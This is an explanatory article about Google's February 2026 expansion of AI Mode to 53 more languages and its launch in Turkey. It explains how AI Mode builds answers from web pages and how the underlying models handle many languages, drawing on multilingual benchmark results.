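# Google's February 2026 expansion of AI Mode to 53 more languages and to Turkey

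## What Google launched in February 2026

AI Mode is the conversational form of Google Search. A user asks a question in everyday language, receives a long answer with links to web pages, and can ask follow-up questions. On 18 February 2026 Google added 53 languages to AI Mode, bringing the total to just under 100. The same day it announced that AI Mode would come to Turkey together with AI Overviews, the short AI-written summaries that Google places above the ordinary results for some searches. In Turkish they are called AI Modu and AI Bakışı. Both ran on Gemini 3, a family of language models that Google had released three months earlier.

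Google had supported Turkish in AI Mode since October 2025, so it was not one of the 53 new languages. But the feature was unavailable in Turkey itself for the next four months, even though a Turkish speaker in Berlin could use it in Turkish.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

*Google AI Mode and AI Overview Finally Live in Türkiye*, an account of the Turkish launch by the search-marketing agency ZEO, gives the example of a user who wants ideas for an affordable honeymoon abroad in a country that requires no visa. Ordinary search returns a list of links. One page may cover visa rules and another hotel prices, so the user has to open several and combine the information. ZEO thought the listed sites probably would not fully meet the request.

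If Google shows an AI Overview for the same search, a short summary naming some destinations appears above those links, with its own links to relevant pages. In AI Mode, an answer with suggestions and sources replaces the list, and the user can then ask for a comparison by budget and season without starting over.

ZEO suggests using AI Overviews for quick questions, such as the date of Valentine's Day, and AI Mode for comparisons and multi-step research. But people can move from one to the other without really deciding to. 9to5Google reported in *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* (2026) that since January 2026, tapping "Show more" to finish reading an Overview has opened AI Mode's chat interface.

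Google's help page describes AI Mode as an extension of AI Overviews with more advanced reasoning. It accepts typed and spoken questions, images and PDF files. Google splits each question into subtopics and searches for them all at once, a technique it calls query fan-out. When confidence in an answer is too low, AI Mode may show a set of links instead. Google warns that AI Mode can misinterpret a page or miss context, and advises users to check important information in more than one place. Adults who turn on search history and personalised recommendations get answers that draw on their past searches and Maps activity, and can also connect Gmail and Google Photos.

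AI Mode is a different product from the Gemini app, Google's stand-alone chatbot, although both run on Gemini models. ZEO blurs the two in its comparison by labeling AI Mode "Gemini / Chat" and listing writing a program or a creative story as typical uses.

### From an American test to 98 entries

Google launched AI Overviews before AI Mode, starting in the United States in May 2024. It expanded them to more than 100 countries that October and to nine European countries on 26 March 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google ends France AI Overviews blackout as 68 users flagged the gap* (2026).

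Google began testing AI Mode in the United States in March 2025, and for the first six months expanded it to new countries but kept it in English. It reached Britain on 28 July, as Budaraju announced in *Google Search* (2025), and about 180 countries and territories in August. In its 21 August notice to users in the Middle East and North Africa, Google (2025) wrote that it was starting in English and looked forward to adding more languages soon.

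Google added Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese in September 2025. These five languages ended six months of English-only access, as McKay noted in *Google expands AI Mode in Search to five new languages*. Google's *AI Mode is now available in five new languages around the world* describes the work as going "far beyond translation" because a search engine also has to handle local information. Spanish followed later that month; HKU SPACE AI Hub's copy of Google's notice, *Try AI Mode in Spanish today* (2025), is dated 24 September.

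On 7 October 2025, Google added more than 35 languages and over 40 countries and territories to AI Mode, bringing the total to over 200 countries and territories (Budaraju, 2025, *AI Mode is now available in more languages and locations*). Google brought Gemini 3 to AI Mode on 18 November (Reid, 2025, *Google Search with Gemini 3*) and made it the default model for AI Overviews worldwide in January 2026.

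In February 2026, Nick Fox, who heads the Google division that includes Search, announced the 53 languages in a post on X and described them as "spoken by more than a billion people globally". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Works In 53 New Languages* (2026) reproduced the post and the full list of supported languages. Many of those speakers could already use AI Mode in a second language, as a Catalan speaker could in Spanish or a Kazakh speaker in Russian. The number of people who gained a first usable version must therefore be smaller than Fox's figure, but it cannot be estimated from his post. The post added the languages only to AI Mode, not to AI Overviews.

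The February list has 98 entries but 96 languages, because Chinese has separate entries for simplified and traditional characters and Serbian has an additional entry for the Latin alphabet. The October list, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Expands To 35 New Languages & 40 Countries* (2025) preserves, has 43 entries, including Turkish and French. All 43 are also on the February list, which therefore adds 55 entries, or 54 languages if Serbian in Latin script is not counted separately, rather than 53.

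Google's varying counts for October suggest where the difference comes from. Before that month, AI Mode worked in seven languages: English, Spanish and the five added in September. Rajan Patel of Google said 36 were added in October, which matches the published list of 43. But Google's *Introducing AI Mode in Arabic* gives the number added as 38, which would make the total 45. Adding February's 53 brings that to 98, the length of the later list. Judging by these totals, Google probably turned on two more entries in the autumn than its October list showed, but the totals don't identify which two.

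In February, Google added thirteen languages native to sub-Saharan Africa, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. The October list had none. Google also added the five official European Union languages that had been missing (Estonian, Irish, Latvian, Maltese and Slovenian), so the list now covers all 24, though it includes Portuguese only in its Brazilian form. Some of the new languages, such as Punjabi, have very large numbers of speakers, while Romansh and Faroese have fewer than a hundred thousand each.

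Google added Kurdish, which millions of Turkey's citizens speak, in the same expansion that brought AI Mode to the country. Google lists the language only as "Kurdish", without specifying Kurmanji, the variety most common in Turkey, or Sorani, which is widespread in Iraq and Iran.

### Languages and countries are separate switches

Google publishes separate lists of languages and of countries and territories. The October 2025 lists, the February 2026 language list and the help page as of 26 June 2026 show that a language can be listed when a country where it is spoken is not, and vice versa.

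| Country and language | Language supported | Country served |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Swedish | October 2025 | October 2025 |
| Estonia, Estonian | February 2026 | By October 2025 |
| Turkey, Turkish | October 2025 | From February 2026 |
| France, French | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Iran, Persian | October 2025 | Not on the June 2026 list |
| Madagascar, Malagasy | Not on the June 2026 list | By October 2025 |

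Sweden is the simple case: Google began rolling out AI Mode in Swedish, in Sweden, on the day of the October announcement. Estonians had the feature by then but had to use it in another language until February. Turkey was the reverse, and so was France. Google had supported French for nine months before it turned on both AI features in France, on 22 July 2026. (The October country list does contain a stray entry for the "Eurozone", to which France belongs, but French users had to wait all the same.)

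Availability depends on the user's physical location. PPC Land quotes a product expert on Google's support forum, who told a traveller puzzled that AI Overviews had disappeared in France that Google adjusts results to where a person is, regardless of the account's home country. A French user would therefore have seen the summaries in Madrid but not in Paris. Similarly, someone in Istanbul in December 2025 could not have brought up AI Mode by changing the interface language to Turkish.

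Google began making AI Overviews and AI Mode available in Turkey on 18 February. ZEO reported that Google announced the change in a blog post that day and described the rollout as gradual. Üsküdar University's *Google's "AI Overview" is convenience for readers but a big risk* (2026) gives 7 March, a little over two weeks later, as the date of full availability. AI Overviews reached Turkey about 21 months after their American debut, and AI Mode about 11 months after its own. Most countries got AI Overviews first and AI Mode later, but Turkey got the two together.

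Google's June help page lists Gemini 3 Pro, a more powerful model that users can select from a menu in AI Mode, as available only in English and in fewer countries than AI Mode itself. Those countries include the United States but not Turkey or any member state of the European Union. The figure of 98 therefore applies only to AI Mode with its standard model.

Google added no languages between February and late June, when its page still listed 98. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Turkey and Syria were the only countries on the June list that had been missing in October. The product itself changed more visibly. In May, three months after AI Mode reached Turkey, Google (2026) announced in its Turkish press text for the I/O developer conference that the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash was available to everyone in Turkey from that day, the day the model was announced, in both AI Mode and the Gemini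 app. A redesigned search box had also arrived.

It is uncertain whether other features will roll out that quickly. In comments that month, Elizabeth Reid, the head of Search, implied that changes to AI Mode could reach markets outside the United States within months. However, Google had published no country-by-country timetable for the features it announced at I/O (Search Engine Journal, 2026).

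### How many people use them

At the same conference, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly active users within a year and that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*, the text on Google's Turkish blog). PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* gives the same figures in English. AI Overviews had just over 1 billion monthly users in October 2024.

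These are worldwide totals with no breakdown by language or country, so they don't measure what the February expansion contributed. They are also hard to compare with the figure closest to the launch, PPC Land's report of more than 75 million daily AI Mode users on 11 February 2026, a week before Fox's post. A monthly count includes everyone who opened AI Mode even once, and the January change to the "Show more" button let people open it when they only wanted to read the rest of a summary. If Google counts those visits, some of the billion did not intend to use a conversational search engine. Pichai did not define an active user in his speech. By July, in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), he described AI Overviews and AI Mode as "one seamless search experience", which makes a separate count for each less informative.

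Kanchwala reported in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that Pichai, discussing the October 2026 results, credited the AI features with the strongest annual growth in Google queries in five years. Pichai also said that AI Mode queries were about three times as long as traditional ones. Budaraju had given nearly the same ratio a year earlier, when AI Mode supported less than half as many languages.

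## How Google Search builds an AI answer

A question three times as long as a traditional one often contains several questions, and a single search rarely answers them all. Google breaks such a question up, searches for each part separately and has a Gemini model write one answer from the results. Google outlines these steps and names most of the models on its help page and in product announcements, but leaves out most of the rules that determine which pages end up in an answer.

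For example, a family in Istanbul might be planning a holiday in Cappadocia, a region of central Turkey known for its rock formations and hot-air balloons. A parent types into AI Mode: "Nisanda iki çocukla dört günlük Kapadokya gezisi planla, bütçemiz 40.000 lira" (plan a four-day trip to Cappadocia in April with two children, our budget is 40,000 lira). The searches and prices below are invented to illustrate the process.

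### Splitting the question

The system first has to identify what the family needs. Having two children affects the room size, the number of tickets and the choice of activities, and the budget has to cover all three. The parent has not said where the family lives, so the system must infer a starting point or leave out the cost of getting to the destination.

The parent could also speak the question, or upload a photo of a cave hotel and ask for something similar but cheaper. This adds a step where errors can occur. If the system mistakes "dört" (four) for "on dört" (fourteen), every later search will be for the wrong holiday. Google's help page does not explain how the system turns speech or a picture into searches.

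Next comes query fan-out, the division of the question into parallel searches. Sood (2026), in *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers*, gives the example of someone who wants a light laptop with a long battery life that can also edit video. Those are three conditions on one product, and a single good review might cover them all. The Cappadocia question is harder because the family needs separate facts, probably from separate pages, that have to fit into one plan. Plausible sub-searches would be:

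| Illustrative sub-search | Meaning | Use in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| İstanbul Kayseri uçak bileti nisan | Flights from Istanbul to Kayseri in April | Travel costs |
| Göreme aile odası fiyatları | Family room prices in Göreme | Cost of three nights |
| Kapadokya çocuklarla gezilecek yerler | Places to visit in Cappadocia with children | Daily plan |
| Göreme Açık Hava Müzesi giriş ücreti | Admission to the Göreme Open-Air Museum | Cost of activities |
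| Kapadokya balon turu çocuk yaş sınırı | Minimum age for children on balloon tours | Whether to suggest a flight |
| Kapadokya nisan hava durumu | Cappadocia weather in April | Outdoor plans |

Running the searches in parallel saves time, but no search can use what another finds. If the cheap flights leave on a Thursday, the hotel search has already run without that date. A second round of searches could fix this, but Google does not mention one on its help page. It also does not give the number of searches per question or say whether a question in Turkish leads to searches only in Turkish. The language could matter a lot for Cappadocia, because many of the region's visitors come from abroad and hotels and tour companies write for them in English.

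Google's help page describes fan-out as part of AI Mode. In a November 2026 announcement, quoted in *Google Search Gets Major Upgrade With Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Schwartz, 2026), Google called it a technique "in Search" more generally. Google also said there that the new model better understands typos and multi-part questions and finds a broader range of links. These are Google's own descriptions, not measurements.

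### Writing from web pages

The searches draw on Google's index, the store of web pages it uses for ordinary results. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining AI Overviews* that Gemini models write AI Overviews from these pages. For AI Mode, Google refers to "multiple data sources", so it may use more than web pages. In either case, if a guesthouse gives its prices only over the phone, the plan will show the correct price only by luck.

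Gemini then writes the answer from the retrieved material, which is known as grounding. Without grounding, a language model can draw only on what it learned in training, which may include a great deal about Göreme's churches but can't include next April's air fares. Grounding gives the model the text of current pages to use as it writes.

Google says only that web content supports the answers "to improve factuality". The model still has to choose between conflicting pages, pick out the right figure, do the arithmetic and write readable text. It can also fill gaps with something it learned in training. A grounded answer may therefore contain sentences that none of the retrieved pages support.

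The links don't fully show which sentences those are. On its help page, Google calls them links "to explore further" in one place and "links for AI sources" in another. A source should support the sentence next to it, while a page for further reading only has to be relevant. Google doesn't explain there whether the system records its sources while the model is writing or looks for matching pages afterward. If it looks for them afterward, a linked page could agree with a sentence without being where the model got it.

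### How one wrong price reaches the answer

Suppose the search for family rooms finds a page from last year that lists a hotel in Göreme at 2,500 lira a night. The hotel now charges 4,000. The other five searches return correct information.

The model adds three hotel nights at 2,500 lira each, 14,000 for flights, 10,000 for food and 6,000 for admission and activities, for a total of 37,500 lira. This is 2,500 lira under the family's budget, so the answer suggests spending the remainder on a pottery workshop in the nearby town of Avanos. But at the hotel's current price, the trip to Göreme costs 42,000 lira without the workshop and 44,500 with it, so the full plan is 4,500 lira over budget.

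The model took the room price of 2,500 lira from an outdated web page. A parent who follows the link beside the price will find the same figure there, and will discover the mistake only by noticing the date. The claim that the trip is within budget is harder to check because no web page contains it. The model worked it out from several pages, including the outdated one.

A current page can cause the same problem if the model mistakes a price per person for the price of the room. Even if every linked page is accurate, a plan made without the sub-search on minimum ages might include a balloon flight that the younger child isn't allowed to board.

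An error in the first answer can also carry over into later ones. AI Mode keeps the context of a conversation, so if the parent asks what a fifth day would cost, the model may add another night at 2,500 lira. Google advises users to ask several versions of a question. This can help because different wording may lead to different searches and pages, and a user who gets conflicting totals has reason to look closer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both totals may come from the same outdated page.

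The parent can also mark the answer as unhelpful. Google uses these ratings and human reviewers to improve its systems, but any improvement will come too late for the family's plan.

### When Google gives an AI answer, and when it gives links

Before Google began leading people to AI Mode from ordinary search, they opened it because they wanted an AI answer. AI Overviews appear without being requested, and Google decides when. In January 2026, Google wrote that they appear "for questions where it's helpful" (*Just ask anything*), and gave sports scores and the weather as cases where a simple result is enough. It did not define "helpful" further, so estimates of how often AI Overviews appear have to come from outside measurements.

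If Google decides not to show an AI Overview, the user sees an ordinary results page and may not notice the omission. AI Mode's main purpose is to give an AI answer, but Google may show a set of links instead when it has too little confidence in "the quality or helpfulness of an AI response".

This fallback probably wouldn't have helped the family. Google describes it as a judgment on the whole response, and with plenty of pages about holidays in Cappadocia, one old room price would hardly make the response look doubtful. The fallback seems better suited to questions on which the system finds very little, such as a question about bus times in a small village, asked in a language with few web pages. Google does not say on the help page how it measures confidence, how often AI Mode falls back to links, or whether the threshold is the same in every language.

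### Which model does the work

AI Mode's default model at the February launch was Gemini 3 Flash, a version of Gemini 3 built for speed. Google had introduced the model to AI Mode in December 2025, and Payne (2025) described the rollout as global in *Google Search with Gemini 3 Flash makes AI Mode feel more*. Google announced "Gemini 3" for AI Overviews without naming a version.

Google Search doesn't necessarily use its default model for every question. Before Gemini 3 became the default for AI Overviews, Google used a program called a router to send it only the most difficult questions, according to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*. On 26 November 2025, Google also began automatically sending the toughest AI Mode questions to the more powerful Gemini 3 Pro, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Now Powering Google AI Mode For Some Queries,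 Automatically* (2025). Two people using the same feature on the same day could therefore get answers from different models.

| Date | AI Mode | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro for the toughest questions | Gemini 3 for the most difficult questions |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash becomes the default | |
| 27 January 2026 | | Gemini 3 becomes the default |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash becomes the default | |
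| 12 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen becomes the default | Gemini 4 Hydrogen for the hardest questions |

Paying subscribers in nearly 120 countries and territories could also choose Gemini 3 Pro themselves, but only in English (Google's *Gemini 3 and Nano Banana Pro in Search*). In December Google opened Pro to everyone in the United States and gave subscribers higher limits. By June 2026 people without a subscription could use it in the other listed countries too, up to a daily limit. Turkey was not on the list, so the family in Istanbul would have had the standard model even if they had subscribed and asked in English.

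Gemini 4 Hydrogen has been the default model in AI Mode since 12 November 2026. Google released it to all Search users worldwide, including those in Turkey, and in every AI Mode language, including Turkish. Robby Stein of Google, whose post Schwartz quotes, wrote that Hydrogen was "being used for your hardest questions in AI Overviews", but he did not name the model that handles the rest. Google gave Gemini 3 the difficult questions in November 2025 and made it the default in January 2026, so Hydrogen may well take over the remaining AI Overviews before long.

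Google has given subscribers stronger models in quick succession. It added Gemini 4 Argon to AI Mode on 13 October for subscribers "globally" (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search's AI Mode Gains Gemini 4 Argon*), and Gemini 4 Carbon followed in early November. On 3 December, Google began rolling out Gemini 4 Neon to all AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, who can select it alongside Hydrogen (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*). "Globally" and "all" probably include subscribers in Turkey, who were excluded from Gemini 3 Pro, but neither the Argon nor the Neon announcement came with a list of countries like the one for Pro.

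A better model might detect that the page with the room price is a year old, or check the age limit for balloon flights. It still couldn't give the family the current price if none of the pages it retrieved contained it.

### How the two features merged

Google had already begun to connect AI Overviews and AI Mode when it launched them in Turkey. It started testing follow-up questions from AI Overviews in December 2025 and released them worldwide on mobile in January 2026. Google said people in its tests preferred a search that flowed into a conversation. By May 2026 the feature also worked on desktop computers (Google's *A new era for AI Search*). The context carries over, so a user who starts from a summary about Cappadocia can ask "what about in October?" without naming the region again. Google may still record the original search and the move to AI Mode as two separate entries in the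 user's account.

In May Google also redesigned the search box, calling it the box's biggest upgrade in more than 25 years. It expands to fit a long question and suggests ways to phrase it. Users can add images, files, videos and open Chrome tabs. People with complicated questions, who previously had a reason to go to AI Mode first, can now put the whole question into the ordinary box, although Google said it would still return a range of results.

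AI Overviews became more like AI Mode in August. AI Mode could already build custom layouts and interactive tools for a particular question, and these began to appear in AI Overviews too, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews*. Later that month, the search marketer Chris Long noticed that some AI Overviews were opening at full length without a click on "Show more". Schwartz (2026) reproduced this in *Google Testing Making AI Overviews Into AI Mode Responses*. The full answers came with a box for follow-up questions, and the ordinary links were far down the page.

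Kerns (2026) wrote in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* that Google made no formal announcement and that the longer summaries seemed to appear only on desktop. Google did confirm the change, however. Hesse (2026) wrote in *Google macht die KI-Antworten in der Suche noch größer* that a summary opens in full when Google's systems determine that a longer answer would be especially helpful. Schwartz (2026) found in *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default* that by 11 November Google was opening summaries in full for all definition searches. This doesn't fit well with the idea that complex questions need the long answers, since asking for a definition is a very simple question.

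Turkey has at least two of these changes. Follow-up questions from AI Overviews were already available worldwide on mobile when the summaries arrived in Turkey in February, and worldwide on desktop by May. Google released the new search box in every country and language that had AI Mode, which by then included Turkey and Turkish. It is unclear whether the summaries that open in full appear in Turkey, because Google gave no list of countries for them and neither Schwartz nor Kerns mentions the country.

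## How one model serves nearly a hundred languages

AI Mode uses the same Gemini model for all its languages. The model that plans a Cappadocia holiday in Turkish can also plan one in Gujarati or Welsh, because Google trained it on text in many languages together. The quality of its answers in a language depends partly on how much text exists in that language, and partly on how closely the language resembles others that have more.

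### Training on many languages at once

A language model processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before training starts, developers build a fixed list of tokens from a large sample of text. Common strings get their own token, and rarer words are split into several. All languages share the list, so the single token "den" might serve as both a Turkish noun ending meaning "from" and a German article. The model distinguishes the two uses by the surrounding tokens.

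During training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous number of passages, and each error leads to small changes in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The same parameters handle every language. Learning about houses separately for Turkish "ev", English "house" and French "maison" would be wasteful, and training tends to produce similar internal patterns for all three words. These shared representations allow a model to use a fact in Turkish that appeared only in its English training text. But the sharing is incomplete, and a model can answer a question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another.

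Languages with little text benefit most from this, especially if a related language has a lot of it. Turkish has five relatives among the languages Google added in February: Azerbaijani, Kazakh, Kyrgyz, Turkmen and Uzbek. They all build words in much the same way, as the phrase "from our houses" shows.

| Language | "From our houses" | In AI Mode since |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | ev-ler-imiz-den | October 2025 |
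| Azerbaijani | ev-lər-imiz-dən | February 2026 |
| Turkmen | öý-ler-imiz-den | February 2026 |
| Uzbek | uy-lar-imiz-dan | February 2026 |
| Kazakh | үй-лер-іміз-ден | February 2026 |

A model trained on a lot of Turkish text needs fewer Azerbaijani examples to learn the order and meaning of that language's word endings. Kazakh uses the Cyrillic alphabet and so shares almost no tokens with Turkish, but the model can still reuse what it has learned about endings. This reuse can also cause mistakes. "Subay" means an army officer in Turkish and an unmarried person in Azerbaijani, and a model trained on too little Azerbaijani text might apply the Turkish meaning in both languages.

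Developers have to decide how much text to use from each language and which languages to train together. AI companies had been guessing at both, according to *Google Cracked the Code for Building AI in 400+ Languages* (Harvey, 2026), an article about ATLAS, a Google study of the problem. Gemini 3 came out before the article, and it is unclear whether Google used the study's results to train it.

After this first stage, a model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers then tune it on sample questions with good answers and on ratings of its own answers. Habits learned mostly from English examples, such as keeping to a user's budget, largely carry over to other languages. Natural phrasing carries over less well, and a poorly tuned model may answer a Turkish question in stiff Turkish or even in English. For Search, Google used what it called a "custom version of Gemini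 2.5" in September 2025, but it didn't say in its announcements which languages the examples used to customise it were in.

### What a Turkish word costs

The Turkish word "evlerimizden" ("from our houses") has four parts: "ev" (house), "-ler" (plural), "-imiz" (our) and "-den" (from). The vowels in the endings change to match the vowels before them, so "from our rooms" is "odalarımızdan", with "-lar", "-ımız" and "-dan". A model has to learn that these are the same three endings in different spellings.

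If a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, split the Turkish word "evlerimizden" into its grammatical parts (ev-ler-imiz-den), it would produce four tokens. The English equivalent, "from our houses," might take three, one per word. Real tokenizers split text by frequency and often cut in places that make no grammatical sense.

Tokens per word is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number of words. Here it is 4 for Turkish, which uses one word made of four tokens, and 1 for English, which uses three words of one token each. The ratio overstates how many more tokens Turkish needs to express the same meaning, since the Turkish phrase has only one more token than the English one.

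The same correction applies to a whole answer. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements of Gemini, and assume the model writes 100 tokens a second.

| Answer with the same content | Words | Tokens per word | Tokens | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 400 | 1.3 | 520 | 5.2 seconds |
| Turkish | 300 | 2.4 | 720 | 7.2 seconds |
| Turkish, with a better tokenizer | 300 | 1.8 | 540 | 5.4 seconds |

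In the second row, Turkish has 85% more tokens per word than English, but the Turkish answer has only 38% more tokens and takes 38% longer to write. A tokenizer with more Turkish pieces on its list would remove most of that difference.

If Google capped both answers at 520 tokens, the Turkish one would end after about 217 of its 300 words. Retrieved web pages also take up more tokens in Turkish, so fewer of them fit. A language with little text and its own script, such as Khmer or Lao, usually needs even more tokens for the same content, because few of its words are common enough in the sample to get their own token.

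### Why not translate through English?

Google could instead translate the question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. This would let Google use a model that works well only in English and add a language as soon as it had a good enough translator.

Translating a question into English and the answer back loses some distinctions. A Turkish speaker might ask "Dayıma ne hediye alayım?" (what present should I buy for my uncle?). "Dayı" means a mother's brother, and a father's brother is "amca". English uses "uncle" for both, so the translation back into Turkish may end up with the wrong word. A model that works directly from the Turkish question still has "dayı" in its input when it writes the answer.

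Some English distinctions disappear in translation. For *Global PIQA*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2025) wrote everyday reasoning questions in English to be translated into 131 language varieties. They had to drop one about sugar because at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for "melt" and "dissolve".

Direct answering doesn't guarantee a better result, because a model may interpret every nuance of a Turkish question correctly and still have less information about the subject to draw on in Turkish than in English.

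### Speakers and text

English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while languages of poorer countries are underrepresented online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026). The number of speakers is therefore a poor guide to how much text a model had to learn from. Google Research lists web pages, recorded speech and video transcripts among its sources. The speech and transcripts may help with languages that people speak more than they write.

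The languages Google added in February vary widely in how many speakers they have and how much text is available. They do not include Persian, which has a large web presence, because Google had already added it in October. Among the new languages, Gujarati, Punjabi, Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic each have tens of millions of speakers but rather little text. Catalan, Basque and Estonian have far fewer speakers but much more text than their size would suggest. Wolof and Quechua have millions of speakers each, but Senegal and the Andean countries do much of their official writing in French and Spanish. Faroese and Romansh have few speakers and little text, although a model can at least draw on Icelandic and the Scandinavian languages for Faroese.

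For each language, *Global PIQA* gives a resource level from 0 (almost no data) to 5 (the most), taken from a 2020 classification, and the score of the best model tested. The speaker numbers in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Language | Speakers | Resource level | Translated questions | Locally written questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punjabi | Over 100 million | 2 | 99% | 96% |
| Gujarati | Tens of millions | 1 | 100% | 95% |
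| Hausa | Tens of millions | 2 | 99% | 98% |
| Yoruba | Tens of millions | 2 | 93% | 90% |
| Catalan | About 10 million | 4 | 99% | 99% |
| Kurdish (Central) | Several million | 1 | Not tested | 91% |
| Basque | Under 1 million | 4 | 99% | 96% |
| Faroese | Under 100,000 | 1 | 100% | 99% |
| *Turkish, for comparison* | *Tens of millions* | *4* | *100%* | *96%* |

The levels are a rough guide. Norwegian is at level 1, below Cebuano at level 3, although Norwegians write a great deal online. Cebuano probably ranks so high because a bot wrote millions of articles for its Wikipedia.

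### Everyday reasoning in 141 language varieties

More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed to *Global PIQA*. For the locally written part, which has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties, *Global PIQA* encouraged questions about local food, customs and objects. Each of these questions has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The translated part has the same 103 questions in every language, each with four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%.

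The test covers 32 of the 54 languages that are new on the February list, and in all 32 the best model scored at least 90% on every part it took. That looks good for Google's expansion, but the best model varied by language and may not have been Google's. The test included Gemini 3 Flash, the default in AI Mode at the February launch, along with Gemini 3.1 Pro and models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The published table gives only the highest score for each language, so it shows what was possible with a 2026 model, which may be better than what AI Mode users got.

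With 100 questions, small differences in score also mean little. A model that scores 96% could easily have scored 92% or 100% on another set of equally difficult questions.

The pattern of failures fits the idea of transfer. Dhundari and Marwari, spoken in the Indian state of Rajasthan, have a resource level of 0, yet the best scores on the translated questions were 99% and 100%. Both languages are close to Hindi. Idoma, a Nigerian language at the same level, has no large close relative and got 37%. Gemini models first translated the questions, and native speakers then corrected the translations. Idoma and Ekpeye, another Nigerian language, needed the most correction, and the models did worst on them. A system that translated through English would probably have struggled with the same languages.

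None of these four languages is in AI Mode. Lingala, Sundanese and Malagasy are also missing. Each has millions of speakers, and the best model scored between 70% and 76% on local questions in them. Google may have left out languages in which its models did badly, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the best model got 93% on local questions in Igbo and Javanese, which are missing too.

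Smaller models show wider gaps. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that anyone can download, averaged 88.1% on the translated questions in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages. Google hasn't published the size of the Flash models in AI Mode, so it is hard to know how far this applies to them.

The 91% result is for Central Kurdish, also called Sorani, so it gives no direct evidence about Kurmanji, the main Kurdish variety in Turkey.

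### Local knowledge in eleven languages

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. Native speakers wrote 1,064 questions from local sources in 11 languages, on subjects such as history, beliefs, customs and idioms. Each question has one short, checkable answer that doesn't change over time. Models aren't given options to choose from, so they can't score half by guessing. The researchers asked each of 21 models every question five times, without web search in the main test.

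The ranking used F-score, which combines the share of all questions a model answered correctly with the share correct among those it attempted. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67.9% of questions correctly and 29.6% incorrectly, and gave no real answer to 2.6%. It was therefore right in 69.6% of its attempts, and its F-score of 68.7 was the highest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came second.

| Language | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
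|---|---|---|---|
| French | 79.7 | 66.5 | 42.8 |
| Russian | 77.1 | 65.3 | 46.3 |
| English | 74.9 | 58.8 | 44.3 |
| Korean | 73.9 | 62.4 | 41.2 |
| Thai | 71.0 | 58.5 | 40.2 |
| Portuguese | 70.7 | 59.4 | 58.6 |
| Malay | 70.4 | 51.8 | 35.7 |
| Spanish | 68.2 | 54.8 | 48.0 |
| Indonesian | 62.9 | 45.4 | 40.6 |
| Chinese | 56.8 | 44.5 | 30.6 |
| Japanese | 52.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 |
| **All questions** | **68.7** | **55.6** | **40.6** |

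The first column doesn't reliably rank Gemini's languages, because the questions differ from language to language. Chen and colleagues note that the Japanese set is harder than most and the Thai and Portuguese sets are easier. Most languages also have only 80 to 95 questions, so a gap of a few points could be chance. Comparing models within one row is safer, since they all answered the same questions.

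Even there, Gemini may have had an advantage, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also marked the answers. It only had to check whether a response contained the reference answer, which leaves less room for favouritism than judging style would. Lenient marking is unlikely to explain a 13-point lead over GPT-5.5, but a different judge would still have been better.

The gap between the two Gemini models matters more for Search. AI Mode's default models were Flash versions for most of 2026, but the only Google Flash model in the test is from the previous generation. Gemini 3 Flash probably falls between the first and last columns, but *MSQA* doesn't show where.

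Chen and colleagues also compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the average gap was 39.1 percentage points, about the difference between 95% confidence and 56% accuracy. If Google relied on the model's stated confidence to decide when AI Mode should fall back to links, many wrong answers about local customs would still reach users, but Google may well use a better method.

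The researchers also translated the questions into English before asking them, which raised the score slightly, from 21.1 to 25.5. Giving the models web search results in the original language had raised it by about as much. Scores this low suggest that the models were weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which might have gained less from translation because it already handled the original languages better. The researchers also found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, which limits how much translating the questions into English can help.

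Training data in the right language also seems to help. On the 84 French questions, a small model trained with an emphasis on French answered 11 correctly (13.1%), against 3 (3.6%) for a general multilingual model of the same size. The evidence is limited, because there were few questions and the two models differ in more than their languages.

### Turkish and the untested languages

*MSQA* leaves out Turkish but lists it among the widely spoken languages to add later. It also has none of the languages Google added in February.

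For Turkish, the main remaining source is *Global PIQA*. The best model correctly answered all the translated questions and 96 of the 100 local ones, which all involve something specific to Turkish culture. This is strong evidence that a current model can understand everyday Turkish. TurkishMMLU, an older set of exam-style questions, was published in 2024 with scores that predate Gemini 3.

Neither test measures how well a model writes Turkish, though writing is most of what AI Mode does. Turkish verbs, for instance, can show whether a speaker knows something directly or second-hand. "Müze kapandı" means "the museum closed", and "müze kapanmış" means "the museum has apparently closed". An AI answer based on a single forum post should use the second form, and a multiple-choice test won't show whether it does.

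Of the 54 new languages, 22 are in neither *MSQA* nor *Global PIQA*:

- **Africa:** Afrikaans, Akan, Oromo, Somali, Southern Sotho, Tswana and Wolof
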